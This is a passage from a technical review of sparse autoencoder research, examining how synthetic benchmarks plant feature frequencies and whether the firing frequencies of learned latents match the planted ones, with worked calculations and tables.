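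Grouping features can also make the planted frequencies much more even than the decay formula alone would. *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) uses exponential decay with $\lambda = 0.99$ over 512 features in 256 dimensions. Applied across all 512, this would make the first feature 170 times as common as the last. But the paper splits the features into 12 groups, picks groups at random, and applies the decay only when choosing three features within a group. It describes one group as active per sample, though its total of 36 active features implies that all 12 are. In either case, if the groups are equally likely, the decay acts only within a group of about 43 features, where $0.99^{42}$ is 0.66. The planted frequencies therefore differ by a factor of only about 1.5, and their histogram is nearly a spike.

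### What Sharkey and colleagues' recipe really plants

A similar problem affects the recipe that Sharkey and colleagues published in 2022, which Heap and colleagues used for their toy models. Heap and colleagues print it in an appendix, as formulas and as Python code. They describe its parameter $\lambda = 0.99$ as setting how sharply a feature's frequency decays with its index. For each sample, the code takes these steps:

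1. It draws 512 correlated normal numbers, one for each feature, with covariance $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$, where $\mathbf{A}$ is a 512 × 512 matrix of standard normal numbers.
2. It passes each number through $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, which gives a value between 0 and 1.
3. It raises the value for feature $i$ to the power $\lambda i$, with $i$ running from 0 to 511.
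4. It rescales the values so that they add up to five, caps them at 1, and uses them as firing probabilities.

The code applies the power to a random number, so the decay isn't exponential, even though a comment in the code calls it that. If the normal numbers had a variance of 1, step 2 would give a uniform variable $U$, and the average after step 3 would be

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U^{\lambda i}\right] = \frac{1}{1 + \lambda i}$$

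This is close to Zipf's law. But the numbers don't have a variance of 1, because the code never normalises the covariance. Each diagonal entry of $\mathbf{A}\mathbf{A}^\top$ is a sum of 512 squared standard normals, or about 512, so each number has a standard deviation of about 22.6. Most of the numbers are therefore far out in the tails of the standard normal, and $\Phi$ maps about 93% of them to within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so the decay has little effect on most of the values.

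The remaining effect can be calculated. For a whole number $a$, $\Phi(t)^a$ is the probability that the largest of $a$ standard normals falls below $t$. If $m_a$ is the expected value of that largest number, $\sigma$ is 22.6, and $Q$ is again the upper-tail probability of the bell curve, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi(\sigma Z)^{a}\right] \approx Q\!\left(\frac{m_a}{\sigma}\right)$$

For the last feature $a$ is about 506 and $m_a$ is about 3.04, which gives 0.45. For feature 1 the answer is 0.50. After rescaling, the planted frequencies are approximately:

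| Feature index | With unit variance | With the code as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 36% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 7% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| 511 | 0.14% | 1.0% |

These figures are calculated from the code that Heap and colleagues print, and Sharkey and colleagues' own implementation may differ. The printed code gives every feature a firing frequency close to 1%, except the one at index 0, where the exponent is zero and the value is therefore always 1. It also correlates the features' firing, because on any one sample about half of them have roughly a 2% chance of firing and the other half have almost none.

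Heap and colleagues found that ordinary L1 autoencoders recover the planted features almost perfectly if the penalty is in a suitable range and there are enough latents. Nearly equal feature frequencies help explain this result. Each feature appears about 90 times in the 9,000 training samples, whereas the rarest would have appeared about 13 times with the intended decay. The result is good evidence that an autoencoder can undo superposition, but very weak evidence about rare features.

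### A test with 3,200 features

Korznikov and colleagues set a harder problem, packing 3,200 features into 100 dimensions with 20 active per sample. They chose this ratio because earlier synthetic studies typically had about twice as many features as dimensions, while practical autoencoders have 32 to 256 times as many latents as dimensions. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the true number active per sample. The four architectures were TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size so that the small ones learn general features and the large ones learn details.

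| | Constant frequency (0.00625) | Log-uniform frequency |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% recovered |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 features above a cosine of 0.8 | 7–9% recovered |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none recovered | 7–9% recovered |
| Explained variance | About 0.67 for the three that failed | About 0.71 for all four |

With constant frequencies, TopK recovered the features, but BatchTopK found only three of 3,200. BatchTopK's explained variance of 0.67 did not reveal this failure. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of active latents in each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions than a limit on the average. TopK succeeded even though the data doesn't follow that limit exactly. Features are activated independently, so the number active per sample varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about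 4.5.

With log-uniform frequencies, all four autoencoders recovered mostly the most common features, though Matryoshka missed some of these and recovered more from the middle of the range. If each autoencoder had found exactly the most common features, those with 7–9% recovery would have found features present in at least one sample in 32 to 39. TopK, with 43% recovery, would have found features as rare as one sample in about 1,100. A researcher who assumed that the recovered 7–9% were all the true features would see a histogram with nothing below a frequency of around 3%, although most true features are rarer than that.

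### Why the loss favours common features

If an autoencoder ignores feature $i$ completely, its squared error, averaged over samples, rises by about

$$p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]\,\|\mathbf{f}_i\|^2 = p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2]$$

because the feature is missing from a fraction $p_i$ of the samples and its direction has length 1. All the features draw their magnitudes from the same distribution, so the cost of ignoring one is proportional to its frequency. For the log-uniform data this gives the following approximate shares, ignoring small corrections for the mean and for overlap between directions:

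| Planted frequency | Features | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.063 | 595 | 84% |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 744 | 14% |
| 0.0001 to 0.001 | 744 | 1.4% |
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 744 | 0.14% |
| 0.000003 to 0.00001 | 372 | 0.01% |

An autoencoder that left out the 1,116 features in the last two rows would lose about 0.15% of the variance. A latent reduces the loss more by representing a second version of a common feature, or a blend of two common features, than by representing one of these 1,116.

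Missing features explain only part of the error. The top 43% of features carry almost 99% of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder that recovered about 43% of the features explained only 71% of it. The rest of the error must come largely from latents that fire on the wrong samples or with the wrong strength.

As a rough calculation, suppose an autoencoder has learned all 3,200 true directions and its encoder simply projects each activation onto them. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so the 20 active features together add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.47 to every projection. A present feature adds about 1 to its own projection, but more than 50 of the nearly 3,200 absent features will also project above 1 by chance. If the encoder keeps the 20 largest projections, about seven will belong to present features and 13 to absent ones. A dictionary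 of true features would therefore not obviously give the best reconstruction, which may be why three of the architectures learned something else.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a general version of this limit. They show that a standard encoder cannot infer the right sparse code for every input, even when the true code is unique and a slower method could find it, and they call this shortfall the amortisation gap. The gap arises because the encoder's values before the nonlinearity can vary in only as many dimensions as the activation has.

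### Power laws in the planted frequencies

Zipf's law is more realistic for language, but fewer experiments use it. In O'Neill and colleagues' main data, each sample has eight dimensions and exactly three active features out of 16, all equally likely. When both the dictionary and the codes were unknown, sparse coding, which solves a small optimisation problem for each sample, inferred the codes over 10% better than an autoencoder did. An appendix uses a Zipf distribution over the features, which they describe as only a beginning in studying features that are not equally likely.

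In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) put 800 features into 20 dimensions and grouped them into 10 clusters of 80. They gave the clusters Zipfian probabilities and tested exponents of 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 2.0. Each sample activated eight features from one cluster. They trained a TopK autoencoder with only 80 latents on 100,000 samples, using three random seeds per setting.

The power law here applies to clusters, and all 80 features in a cluster share one frequency, so the histogram of planted frequencies has 10 spikes of equal height. The calculated frequencies range from 0.34% to 3.4% with an exponent of 1.0, and from 0.065% to 6.5% with an exponent of 2.0. Neither histogram resembles one of token counts, which has a large number of rare items.

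Song and colleagues found that common clusters get more than their share of latents. If cluster $i$ has probability $p_i$, the number of latents matched to it is roughly

$$D_i = d_{\text{sae}}\,\frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $d_{\text{sae}}$ is the dictionary width. A value of $\beta$ above 1 means that a cluster twice as common gets more than twice as many latents. The fitted values were:

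| Zipf exponent | Fitted $\beta$ | Latents for the commonest cluster | Latents for the rarest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.343 | 36 | 1.6 |
| 1.1 | 1.455 | – | – |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | – | – |
| 2.0 | 1.256 | 61 | 0.2 |

The last two columns are calculated from the formula. With an exponent of 1.0, the most common cluster supplies 34% of the samples and takes 45% of the latents. The fitted $\beta$ doesn't rise or fall steadily with the exponent, so there is no sign that a steeper power law strengthens the autoencoder's bias toward common clusters, although it does make the planted frequencies more unequal.

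Song and colleagues also suggest that a single dictionary can have too many latents for its common clusters and too few for its rare ones. The formula doesn't show that in this sweep, because even the most common cluster gets fewer latents than it has features (36 to 61 for 80). When all 800 features were equally likely, the average match between a latent and its assigned true feature was 0.75. Random latents would score about 0.67 in 20 dimensions, so the autoencoder had learned something, but much less than the score of 0.75 alone suggests.

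A second model imitates language more closely, with 50,000 clusters of eight features each. Cluster frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.05 down to rank 40,000, then fall off steeply. Song and colleagues report how similar two training runs are, but not how well either recovers the true features. Recovery would be hard to define here. Each sample activates eight features, and a cluster has only eight, so all of them fire together whenever their cluster appears. Because their magnitudes are Gaussian, a rotated set of eight directions would generate the same distribution of data.

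Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, varied the number of features (3,072, 6,144, 9,216 or 12,288) and the Zipf exponent of their frequencies (0, 0.5, 0.7 or 1.0), with 768 dimensions and an average of 60 active features. Each of the 16 settings had a million samples, five passes over the data and three seeds. They compared six kinds of autoencoder with their own method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning, which replaces the encoder with an optimisation for each sample, as sparse coding does. After choosing the active latents, the method adjusts their strengths without the sparsity penalty. It also penalises latents that fire together and point in nearly the same direction.

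The autoencoders generally recovered the features well when there were few of them and their frequencies were fairly equal. Recovery fell sharply as the number of features grew and the exponent rose. Choi and colleagues' method recovered nearly all the features in all 16 settings, which is strong evidence that the data contained the information needed and the autoencoders failed to extract it.

The planted frequencies have a milder tail than their exponents may suggest. If 60 features are active on average and their frequencies follow Zipf's law with an exponent of 1, the six most common would have to fire on more than 100% of samples, so the top of the planted histogram has to be cut off. The rarest of 12,288 features fires on roughly one sample in 2,000, or about 500 in a million. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, half the features are rarer than that. Near-perfect recovery at an exponent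 of 1 therefore doesn't show that the method would find a feature that occurs three times in a million.

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is an exact combination of at most $K$ features with well-separated directions. They prove that a dictionary too small to hold all the features still recovers the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary recovers more of them, in order from most to least common. They call this the recovery principle. The guarantee requires that the sparsity is suitable, that no two features always occur together, and that the loss is within a constant factor of the lowest a dictionary of that size could reach.

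Because of that last condition, the failures in Korznikov and colleagues' test don't contradict the theorem. A dictionary of 3,200 latents could hold all 3,200 features, so the best possible loss is close to zero. An autoencoder that leaves 29% or 33% of the variance unexplained is far above that, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Even so, with log-uniform frequencies the common features came first.

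### Where the results conflict

The sharpest conflict is over TopK when all features are equally likely. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of its features, while Choi and colleagues' scores, which average the cosine between each true feature and the latent paired with it, collapse as the number of features grows:

| Features in 768 dimensions | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder |
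|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.982 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.810 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.227 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.181 |

For the largest dictionary, chance would give a score of about 0.13. The older ReLU design also beats TopK here. Song and colleagues found the reverse in a problem with only 16 features in eight dimensions, where TopK scored 0.97 and the standard autoencoder 0.63.

One possible explanation is that some of the problems contain too little information. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, says that $K$ active features out of $N$ can be identified in $M$ dimensions if $M$ is larger than a constant times $K \ln(N/K)$. Taking the constant as 1 gives a crude yardstick:

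| Data | Features $N$ | Dimensions $M$ | Active $K$ | $K\ln(N/K)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues' recipe | 512 | 256 | 5 | 23 |
| Marks and colleagues | 512 | 256 | 36 | 96 |
| O'Neill and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Choi and colleagues, smallest | 3,072 | 768 | 60 | 236 |
| Choi and colleagues, largest | 12,288 | 768 | 60 | 319 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 20 | 102 |
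| Song and colleagues, 10 clusters | 800 | 20 | 8 | 37 |

The yardstick fits some of the results. By this measure, Sharkey and colleagues' recipe is very easy and Song and colleagues' 10-cluster data is beyond the line, although knowing that all the active features come from one cluster makes the latter easier than the table implies. But the conflicting TopK results are the opposite of what the yardstick predicts. TopK succeeds on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which sits on the line, and fails in Choi and colleagues' largest setting, which is well within it.

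Planted frequency doesn't explain the difference either, because it is similar in both experiments. Each feature fires on 0.63% of Korznikov and colleagues' samples and 0.49% of Choi and colleagues'. The remaining possible explanations are the size of the problem and how the autoencoders were trained. Choi and colleagues plant nearly four times as many features, with three times as many active at once, and five passes over a million samples may be too little training for a TopK autoencoder at that size. This is a guess, because neither experiment varies these factors one at a time.

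The feature magnitudes may also affect how TopK compares with ReLU. Song and colleagues draw theirs from a normal distribution, so half of them are negative. A ReLU latent can't output a negative number, so a standard autoencoder would need two latents for each feature, but it has only one. The TopK encoder in their proof keeps signed values. Korznikov and colleagues and Choi and colleagues use only positive magnitudes, which avoids this problem. By calculation, randomly chosen latents would score about 0.6 in Song and colleagues' tiny problem. The standard autoencoder scored 0.63, so it seems to have learned nothing, which the negative magnitudes might explain.

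### Agreement between runs as a substitute for the truth

Researchers can't measure recovery in real models, so several of these papers propose measuring whether two training runs find the same latents. Across their synthetic settings, Choi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between this consistency and recovery of the true dictionary. Song and colleagues found that consistency and recovery rise together during training, but that consistency falls below recovery when the autoencoder has more latents than there are true features. With 160 latents for 80 features, the match to the true features was 0.95 and the match between runs was 0.77, because different runs kept different duplicates.

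On real activations, latents that fire more often are more consistent across training runs, just as more frequent features are recovered better on artificial data. Song and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M and paired the latents from different runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.51 for the 127 pairs that fired least, on 0.1 to 2.4 tokens per million, and 0.96 for the 33 that fired most. If consistency is a fair proxy for recovery, the latents on the left side of this histogram are the least trustworthy. However, a latent that fires on one token in a million has had very few examples to train on, so an inconsistent latent could still be a poor estimate of a real feature.

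Two runs can also learn nearly identical latents that match no true feature. When Marks and colleagues trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on their synthetic data, similarity between runs correlated with similarity to the true features at only 0.625. About 15 latents per autoencoder were nearly identical in both runs but matched no true feature, and they fired much less often than the others. In some runs there were only about five such latents. Marks and colleagues could tell within the first 100 training steps which starting weights would produce the larger group, because those autoencoders had more latents that never fired.

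If the planted frequencies in that data really differ by only a factor of 1.5, there were no rare features for those latents to represent. In that case, an autoencoder can produce a group of rarely firing latents, and reproduce it from a different random seed, even when every true feature is common.

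## Does the measured histogram match the planted one?

An autoencoder can find a feature's direction and still fire on the wrong samples, so a good recovery score doesn't guarantee that the latents' frequencies match the planted ones. No published study seems to show the two histograms side by side, but some measure precision and recall, which determine how much the histograms differ.

### From precision and recall to frequency

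Suppose a latent's decoder vector points along a true feature that is present on a fraction $p$ of samples. The latent's recall $R$ is the share of those samples on which it fires. Its precision $P$ is the share of its firings on which the feature is present. If $q$ is the latent's measured firing frequency, the samples where both happen make up a fraction $pR$ of the data, and also a fraction $qP$. So

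$$q = p\,\frac{R}{P}$$

A latent's measured firing frequency matches the planted feature's frequency whenever recall equals precision, even if both are low. For example, if a feature is active on 1% of samples and recall and precision are both 0.5, the latent also fires on 1% of samples, but half of those firings are mistakes.

Rare features suffer most from false positives, because they are absent from nearly every sample. Write $\phi$ for the share of feature-free samples on which the latent fires anyway. Then $q = pR + (1-p)\phi$. A feature at 1 in 10,000, with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, gives 0.00008 correct firings per sample and 0.001 wrong ones. The latent fires at about $1.1 \times 10^{-3}$, a full histogram bar to the right of its feature, with a precision of 7%. The same recall and false-positive rate at other frequencies give:

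| Planted frequency | Measured frequency | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.081 | 99% |
| 0.01 | 0.0090 | 89% |
| 0.001 | 0.0018 | 44% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 7% |
| 0.00001 | 0.0010 | 0.8% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.08% |

The planted firing frequencies span five orders of magnitude, but the measured ones span less than two. The rare tail disappears, and its latents cluster at frequencies just above one in a thousand.

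The pile need not be at a firing frequency of 0.1%. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents with an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.08% of samples, so the latents can't all have a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A wider dictionary with the same L0 must have a lower false-positive rate. Real latents also have different false-positive rates, which would spread the pile out.

Many papers report only F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. That is still enough to limit the error in frequency:

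$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1} \;\le\; \frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \frac{2}{F_1}-1$$

At an F1 of 0.88, the measured frequency is between 0.79 and 1.27 times the true one, a shift of about a tenth of a histogram bar in either direction. At an F1 of 0.5, it can be off by a factor of three. An error of a factor of ten is possible only when F1 is 0.18 or below, as it is for the latent in the worked case, which has an F1 of 0.14.

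A good recovery score does not limit how far the latents' firing frequencies can be from the planted ones. Choi and colleagues trained their TopK autoencoders with 60, 90 and 120 active latents on data with about 60 active features, and reported whichever setting did best. If 120 did best, and the dictionary had as many latents as there were features, the average latent fired about twice as often as the average feature, no matter how well the directions matched.

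### The SynthSAEBench data

*SynthSAEBench* is the fullest test of both direction and firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put 16,384 features into 768 dimensions. They estimate that these features overlap about as much as a billion would in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The firing probabilities follow a Zipf curve with an exponent of 0.5, scaled to run from 0.4 down to 0.0005.

The benchmark's features depend on one another, unlike those in most earlier synthetic data. It arranges 10,880 of them in 128 trees, with four children per node and three levels below the root. A child can fire only when its parent does, at most one of a node's four children can fire at a time, and a child fires more strongly when its parent does. Weak random correlations link the firing of all the features. On average, 34 features are active per sample.

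The planted histogram probably differs slightly from the specified one. A pure power law with this exponent spans a factor of 128 over 16,384 ranks, but the stated range is a factor of 800, so the curve needs rescaling. If the rescaling is linear, the probabilities add up to about 59, not 34. The tree rules can explain such a gap, because in most families the four children's specified probabilities add up to more than their parent's, which is impossible if only one child can fire at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso correct for the hierarchy but call the correction approximate. A fair comparison should therefore use frequencies counted from the generated data, not those from the formula.

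They trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples, with L0 from 15 to 45 and five random seeds at each value. They deliberately used fewer latents than planted features, because they expect language models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. As a result, the average latent fires on 0.37% to 1.1% of samples, while the average feature fires on 0.21%. The measured histogram would therefore be shifted toward higher frequencies than the planted one even if every latent were perfect.

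To score an autoencoder, they pair latents with true features one to one and average the cosine similarities. Separately, they match each latent to the feature its decoder vector resembles most and compute the latent's precision, recall and F1 as a detector of that feature.

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction | Match to true features | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 peaking near 0.88 | Most of any type at low L0 |
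| BatchTopK | Middling | Middling | Some at an L0 of 15 |
| JumpReLU | Close to BatchTopK | Close to BatchTopK | Few |
| Standard L1 | Poor in a variant with deeper trees | Poor in the same variant | No problem after a gradual warm-up |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor | None |

If every latent had an F1 near the mean of 0.88, the measured histogram would nearly match the planted one. But the mean would also be 0.88 if 88% of latents scored 1 and the rest scored 0, and then about an eighth of the histogram would be meaningless.

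In the paper's precision and recall curves, recall rises and precision falls as L0 increases, and both changes raise $R/P$. Increasing L0 therefore raises the latents' firing frequencies relative to those of their features, so the frequencies may match at some L0 even if the latents are never good detectors.

The activations contain the information needed to get the frequencies right. Logistic regression probes, trained with the true labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average precision of 0.980 and recall of 0.968. With those averages, a histogram of the probes' firings would be off by about 1%. The comparison favours the probes, which receive labels and a threshold tuned for each feature, but it shows that a more accurate histogram was possible.

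When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made each feature's strength vary more from sample to sample, the decoder directions improved but F1 for firing fell in every type of autoencoder. They suggest that high variance makes directions stand out but also makes weak firings hard to distinguish from the overlap with other features.

The dead latents matter more for the histogram than the paper's discussion implies. At an L0 of 15, some Matryoshka and BatchTopK latents were silent or nearly silent on a million evaluation samples, though according to the paper they do still fire occasionally. The rarest planted feature should fire about 500 times in a million samples, and still about 250 times even if the tree rules halved its rate. So these latents fire less often than any planted feature.

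### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and detects badly

A Matching Pursuit autoencoder has no separate encoder. It picks the latent whose direction best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains until it has picked $k$ latents. This is more flexible than choosing all the latents at once, and the reconstruction is excellent.

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536, which changes how much the features overlap. With more overlap, the other autoencoders all reconstructed less of the variance. Matching Pursuit reconstructed more, but its F1 and its match to the true directions got worse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was fitting the accidental overlap between features.

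Suppose a sample contains one feature and the matching latent has a cosine of 0.9 with it. Subtracting the latent leaves 19% of the squared length. With $k = 25$ and no rule for stopping early, the procedure has 24 picks left, and each goes to the latent that best matches the remainder. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match removes about 5% of the remaining squared length in 256 dimensions and about 1% in 1,536 dimensions. Crowded directions therefore let the extra picks improve reconstruction more, but each of these picks is a false positive for some absent feature and raises the chosen latent's frequency.

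Flexible encoders don't always overfit. Choi and colleagues recovered the planted features with per-sample optimisation, although their features fire independently, unlike the benchmark's.

### Too few latents, or the wrong L0

*Sparse but Wrong* uses a smaller model with 50 orthogonal features, whose firing frequencies fall steadily from 34.5% to 5%. The paper reports that 11 are active on average, so the average feature fires on 22% of samples.

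An autoencoder with 25 latents should ideally learn the 25 most common features, which account for 7.6 of the 11 features active in an average sample. Its average latent would then fire on 30% of samples, and the rarer half of the features would be missing from the histogram. If an experimenter instead sets L0 to 11 to match the data, the average latent fires on 44% of samples, more often than the most common true feature. The latents were cleanest at an L0 near 7.6, though some features without a latent of their own still leaked in.

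With 50 latents, enough for every feature, L0 alone can distort the frequencies:

| L0 of the autoencoder | Average latent frequency | What the paper found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | Every latent mixes features, most badly those for common features |
| 11 | 22% | Every feature learned exactly |
| 18 | 36% | Many latents correct, others mix features |

At an L0 of 5, the latents can cover at most 5 of the 11 firings per sample, so pooled recall can't exceed 45%. At an L0 of 18, if each latent has its own feature, at least 7 of every 18 firings are wrong, so pooled precision can't exceed 61%.

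Training doesn't correct a low L0 by itself, because mixing features lowers the loss. At an L0 of 5, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one built by hand from the true features. Autoencoders whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training kept many wrong features, while those whose L0 came down from 20 learned the right ones. JumpReLU's L0 stayed near the correct value over a wide range of penalties, despite its reputation for sensitivity.

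The paper's proof contains an example of how this changes a histogram. Feature 1 fires alone on 40% of samples, both features fire on another 40%, and neither fires on the rest, so the true frequencies are 80% and 40%. The autoencoder can use only one latent per sample. The proof keeps the second latent on feature 2 and shows that the first does better by mixing the two features. By calculation, an even better solution uses one latent for feature 1 and one for the sum of the two features. This reconstructs every sample perfectly, but each latent fires on 40% of samples, so the measured frequencies are equal even though feature 1 fires twice as often as feature 2.

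Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best L0 is near 200 for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They base the estimate on how similar the decoder vectors are to one another, and that L0 also gave the best probing scores. They argue that most public autoencoders, many with an L0 below 100, are too sparse. If the right L0 is 200, the average firing frequency in an autoencoder with an L0 of 50 is a quarter of what it should be. They warn that decoder similarity is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the exact optimum, so the size of any shift in published histograms is uncertain.

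### Absorption and hedging

Absorption makes the latent for a general feature fire less often than the feature itself. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) planted four features at right angles to each other, one firing on 25% of samples and three on 5%. When all four fired independently, an autoencoder with four latents separated them perfectly. When feature 1, still at 5%, could fire only alongside the common feature 0, the latent for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 took over part of feature 0's direction. A sparsity penalty favours this solution because reconstruction stays perfect while one latent fires instead of two.

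The general latent now fires on 20% of samples instead of 25%. It has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.8, and its decoder direction is exactly right. The specific latent fires at the right frequency, but its decoder direction is wrong. The shift in frequency grows with more children. If specific latents absorbed 90% of the occurrences of a feature present on 5% of tokens, the feature's general latent would fire on only 0.5% of tokens, a whole bar to the left in the histogram.

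The same thing happens in language models. In an autoencoder for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word fires instead. The S latent detects words beginning with S with an F1 of 0.81, so it fires between 0.68 and 1.47 times as often as it should. Across the public Gemma autoencoders, letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall when L0 was low, so they fired too rarely. When L0 was high, they tended to have low precision and high recall, so they fired too often.

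Splitting is a milder version of the problem. In one of these autoencoders, one latent fires on words beginning with a capital L and another on words beginning with a lowercase l. The single feature "begins with L" then appears twice in the histogram, each time at a fraction of its frequency.

Hedging occurs when the dictionary is too narrow. In Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), *Feature Hedging*, an autoencoder with a single latent faces two features at right angles, the first on 25% of samples. The latent ought to represent feature 1 alone. The last column follows from the stated probabilities:

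| Relation of feature 2 to feature 1 | What the latent learns | Latent frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Feature 1 | 25% |
| Fires only with feature 1 | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2 | 25% |
| Fires more often with feature 1 | The same, if the L1 penalty is low | Up to 32.5% |
| Fires less often with feature 1 | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 | About 25% |

In the second row, the latent's direction is wrong but its frequency is right, because feature 2 is present only on samples that also contain feature 1. In the third row, feature 2 is present without feature 1 on 7.5% of samples, and the latent may fire on those too. A strong enough penalty prevented the latent from mixing the two features. Even in the first row, the histogram omits feature 2, which is present on 20% of samples, because the autoencoder represents it only through the decoder bias, a constant that has no firing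 frequency.

Hedging damages a latent's direction more than its frequency, at least in these cases, while absorption can damage a general latent's frequency more than its direction. Neither is easy to fix, because widening the dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and checking how far the old latents moved along the new directions. The effect was much larger at widths of 4,096 and below, and it hadn't reached zero at 65,536.

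### Do equal features give equal latents?

The most direct way to test how much the autoencoder itself contributes to the spread of firing frequencies would be to give every true feature the same frequency and plot a histogram of the latents' frequencies. If the histogram is still wide, the width comes from the autoencoder. No published study seems to have plotted this, although several have generated suitable data.

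In easy cases, where the features are at right angles and there is a latent for each, features that fire equally often seem to give latents that fire equally often. In *A is for Absorption*, three of the four independent features each fire on 5% of samples, and since the encoder separated them perfectly, their latents should also fire on 5%. *Sparse but Wrong* has five features that each fire on 40% of samples, and at the correct L0 the autoencoder learns all five exactly.

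The constant-frequency data of Korznikov and colleagues is a harder case because its features are crowded. However, they report the latents' directions but not their firing frequencies. The most interesting histogram would be that of the BatchTopK latents, because they reconstructed the data while representing something other than the planted features.

*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also has data suited to this comparison. Each sample has exactly five of 100 features active, chosen with equal probability, so every feature fires on 5% of samples. The autoencoder has 100 latents, with five active per sample. To study dead latents, the paper adds a constant offset in one dimension and varies its size. Any dead latent is a departure from the planted histogram. If 20 latents died, the other 80 would have to fire on 6.25% of samples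 on average.

Geometry alone shouldn't spread the firing rates much. If an encoder for Korznikov and colleagues' data projected each activation onto the true directions and used one shared threshold, the calculated difference in firing rates due to some directions being more crowded than others would be only about 9%. These rates would appear as a single spike on a histogram with one bar per factor of ten. A histogram several bars wide would have to come from what the autoencoder learned.

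Training can produce latents that fire at different frequencies even when the features are equally frequent. In one small example, two independent features at right angles are each present on half the samples with strength 1, and the autoencoder has two latents but can use only one per sample. The average number of active features is 1, which matches this limit. If each latent learns one feature, the autoencoder misses a feature on the 25% of samples that contain both, for an average squared error of 0.25. If the first latent instead tilts about 32 degrees from feature 1 towards feature 2 and fires on every sample containing feature 1, the error falls to 0.096, and the latents fire on 50% and 25% of samples.

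That is a factor of two, while real histograms span several factors of ten, so it answers the question only in principle. The closest published result to a wide histogram from nearly equal features is the group of rarely firing latents that Marks and colleagues found on their synthetic data. The experiment needs no new tools, because *SynthSAEBench* has a setting that gives every feature the same firing probability. At a probability of 0.625%, a million samples would give about 6,250 firings per feature, with a random error near 1%.

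### Is synthetic data a lower bound?

*SynthSAEBench* builds its activations as sums of feature directions, which autoencoders are designed to separate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call it a "controlled lower-bound test" and argue that an architecture that fails on it is unlikely to work on a real model. They attribute failures to the autoencoders and their training, because the benchmark exactly satisfies the autoencoders' assumption about how features are represented. Korznikov and colleagues similarly argue that their independent features make the problem easier than it would be in practice.

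Real activations may not be built this way. Some features may be curved or multidimensional, and nobody knows the right number of features, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list most of these limits. They would reply that an unknown complication can only make things harder, which is plausible for many complications.

The benchmark paper calculates that even ten trillion random features would overlap less in a model with 6,000 or more dimensions than the benchmark's features do. On that measure, the benchmark is harder than a large language model, and an autoencoder could fail on it because of crowding that wouldn't occur in such a model. The argument works better for comparing architectures. Their ranking held up under changes to the correlations, the firing probabilities, the spread of strengths and the depth of the trees, and it agrees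 with the ranking on language-model benchmarks.

Success on synthetic data is weaker evidence than failure. Korznikov and colleagues' TopK autoencoder did far better than the others on their constant-frequency data, but on real activations it had no such advantage over versions with frozen random parts. They attribute its success on the synthetic data to the simplified setup.

There is a good case for applying the lower-bound argument to frequencies, because at a given recall and false-positive rate, precision falls as features get rarer. The benchmark's rarest features fire about once in 2,000 samples, and features rarer than that should be harder still. But the argument has a serious gap, because the planted frequencies are partly a guess. Like Korznikov and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso justify them partly by the firing frequencies of trained latents, which may not match those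 of features. The fit they cite also has an exponent of about 1.0 rather than 0.5.

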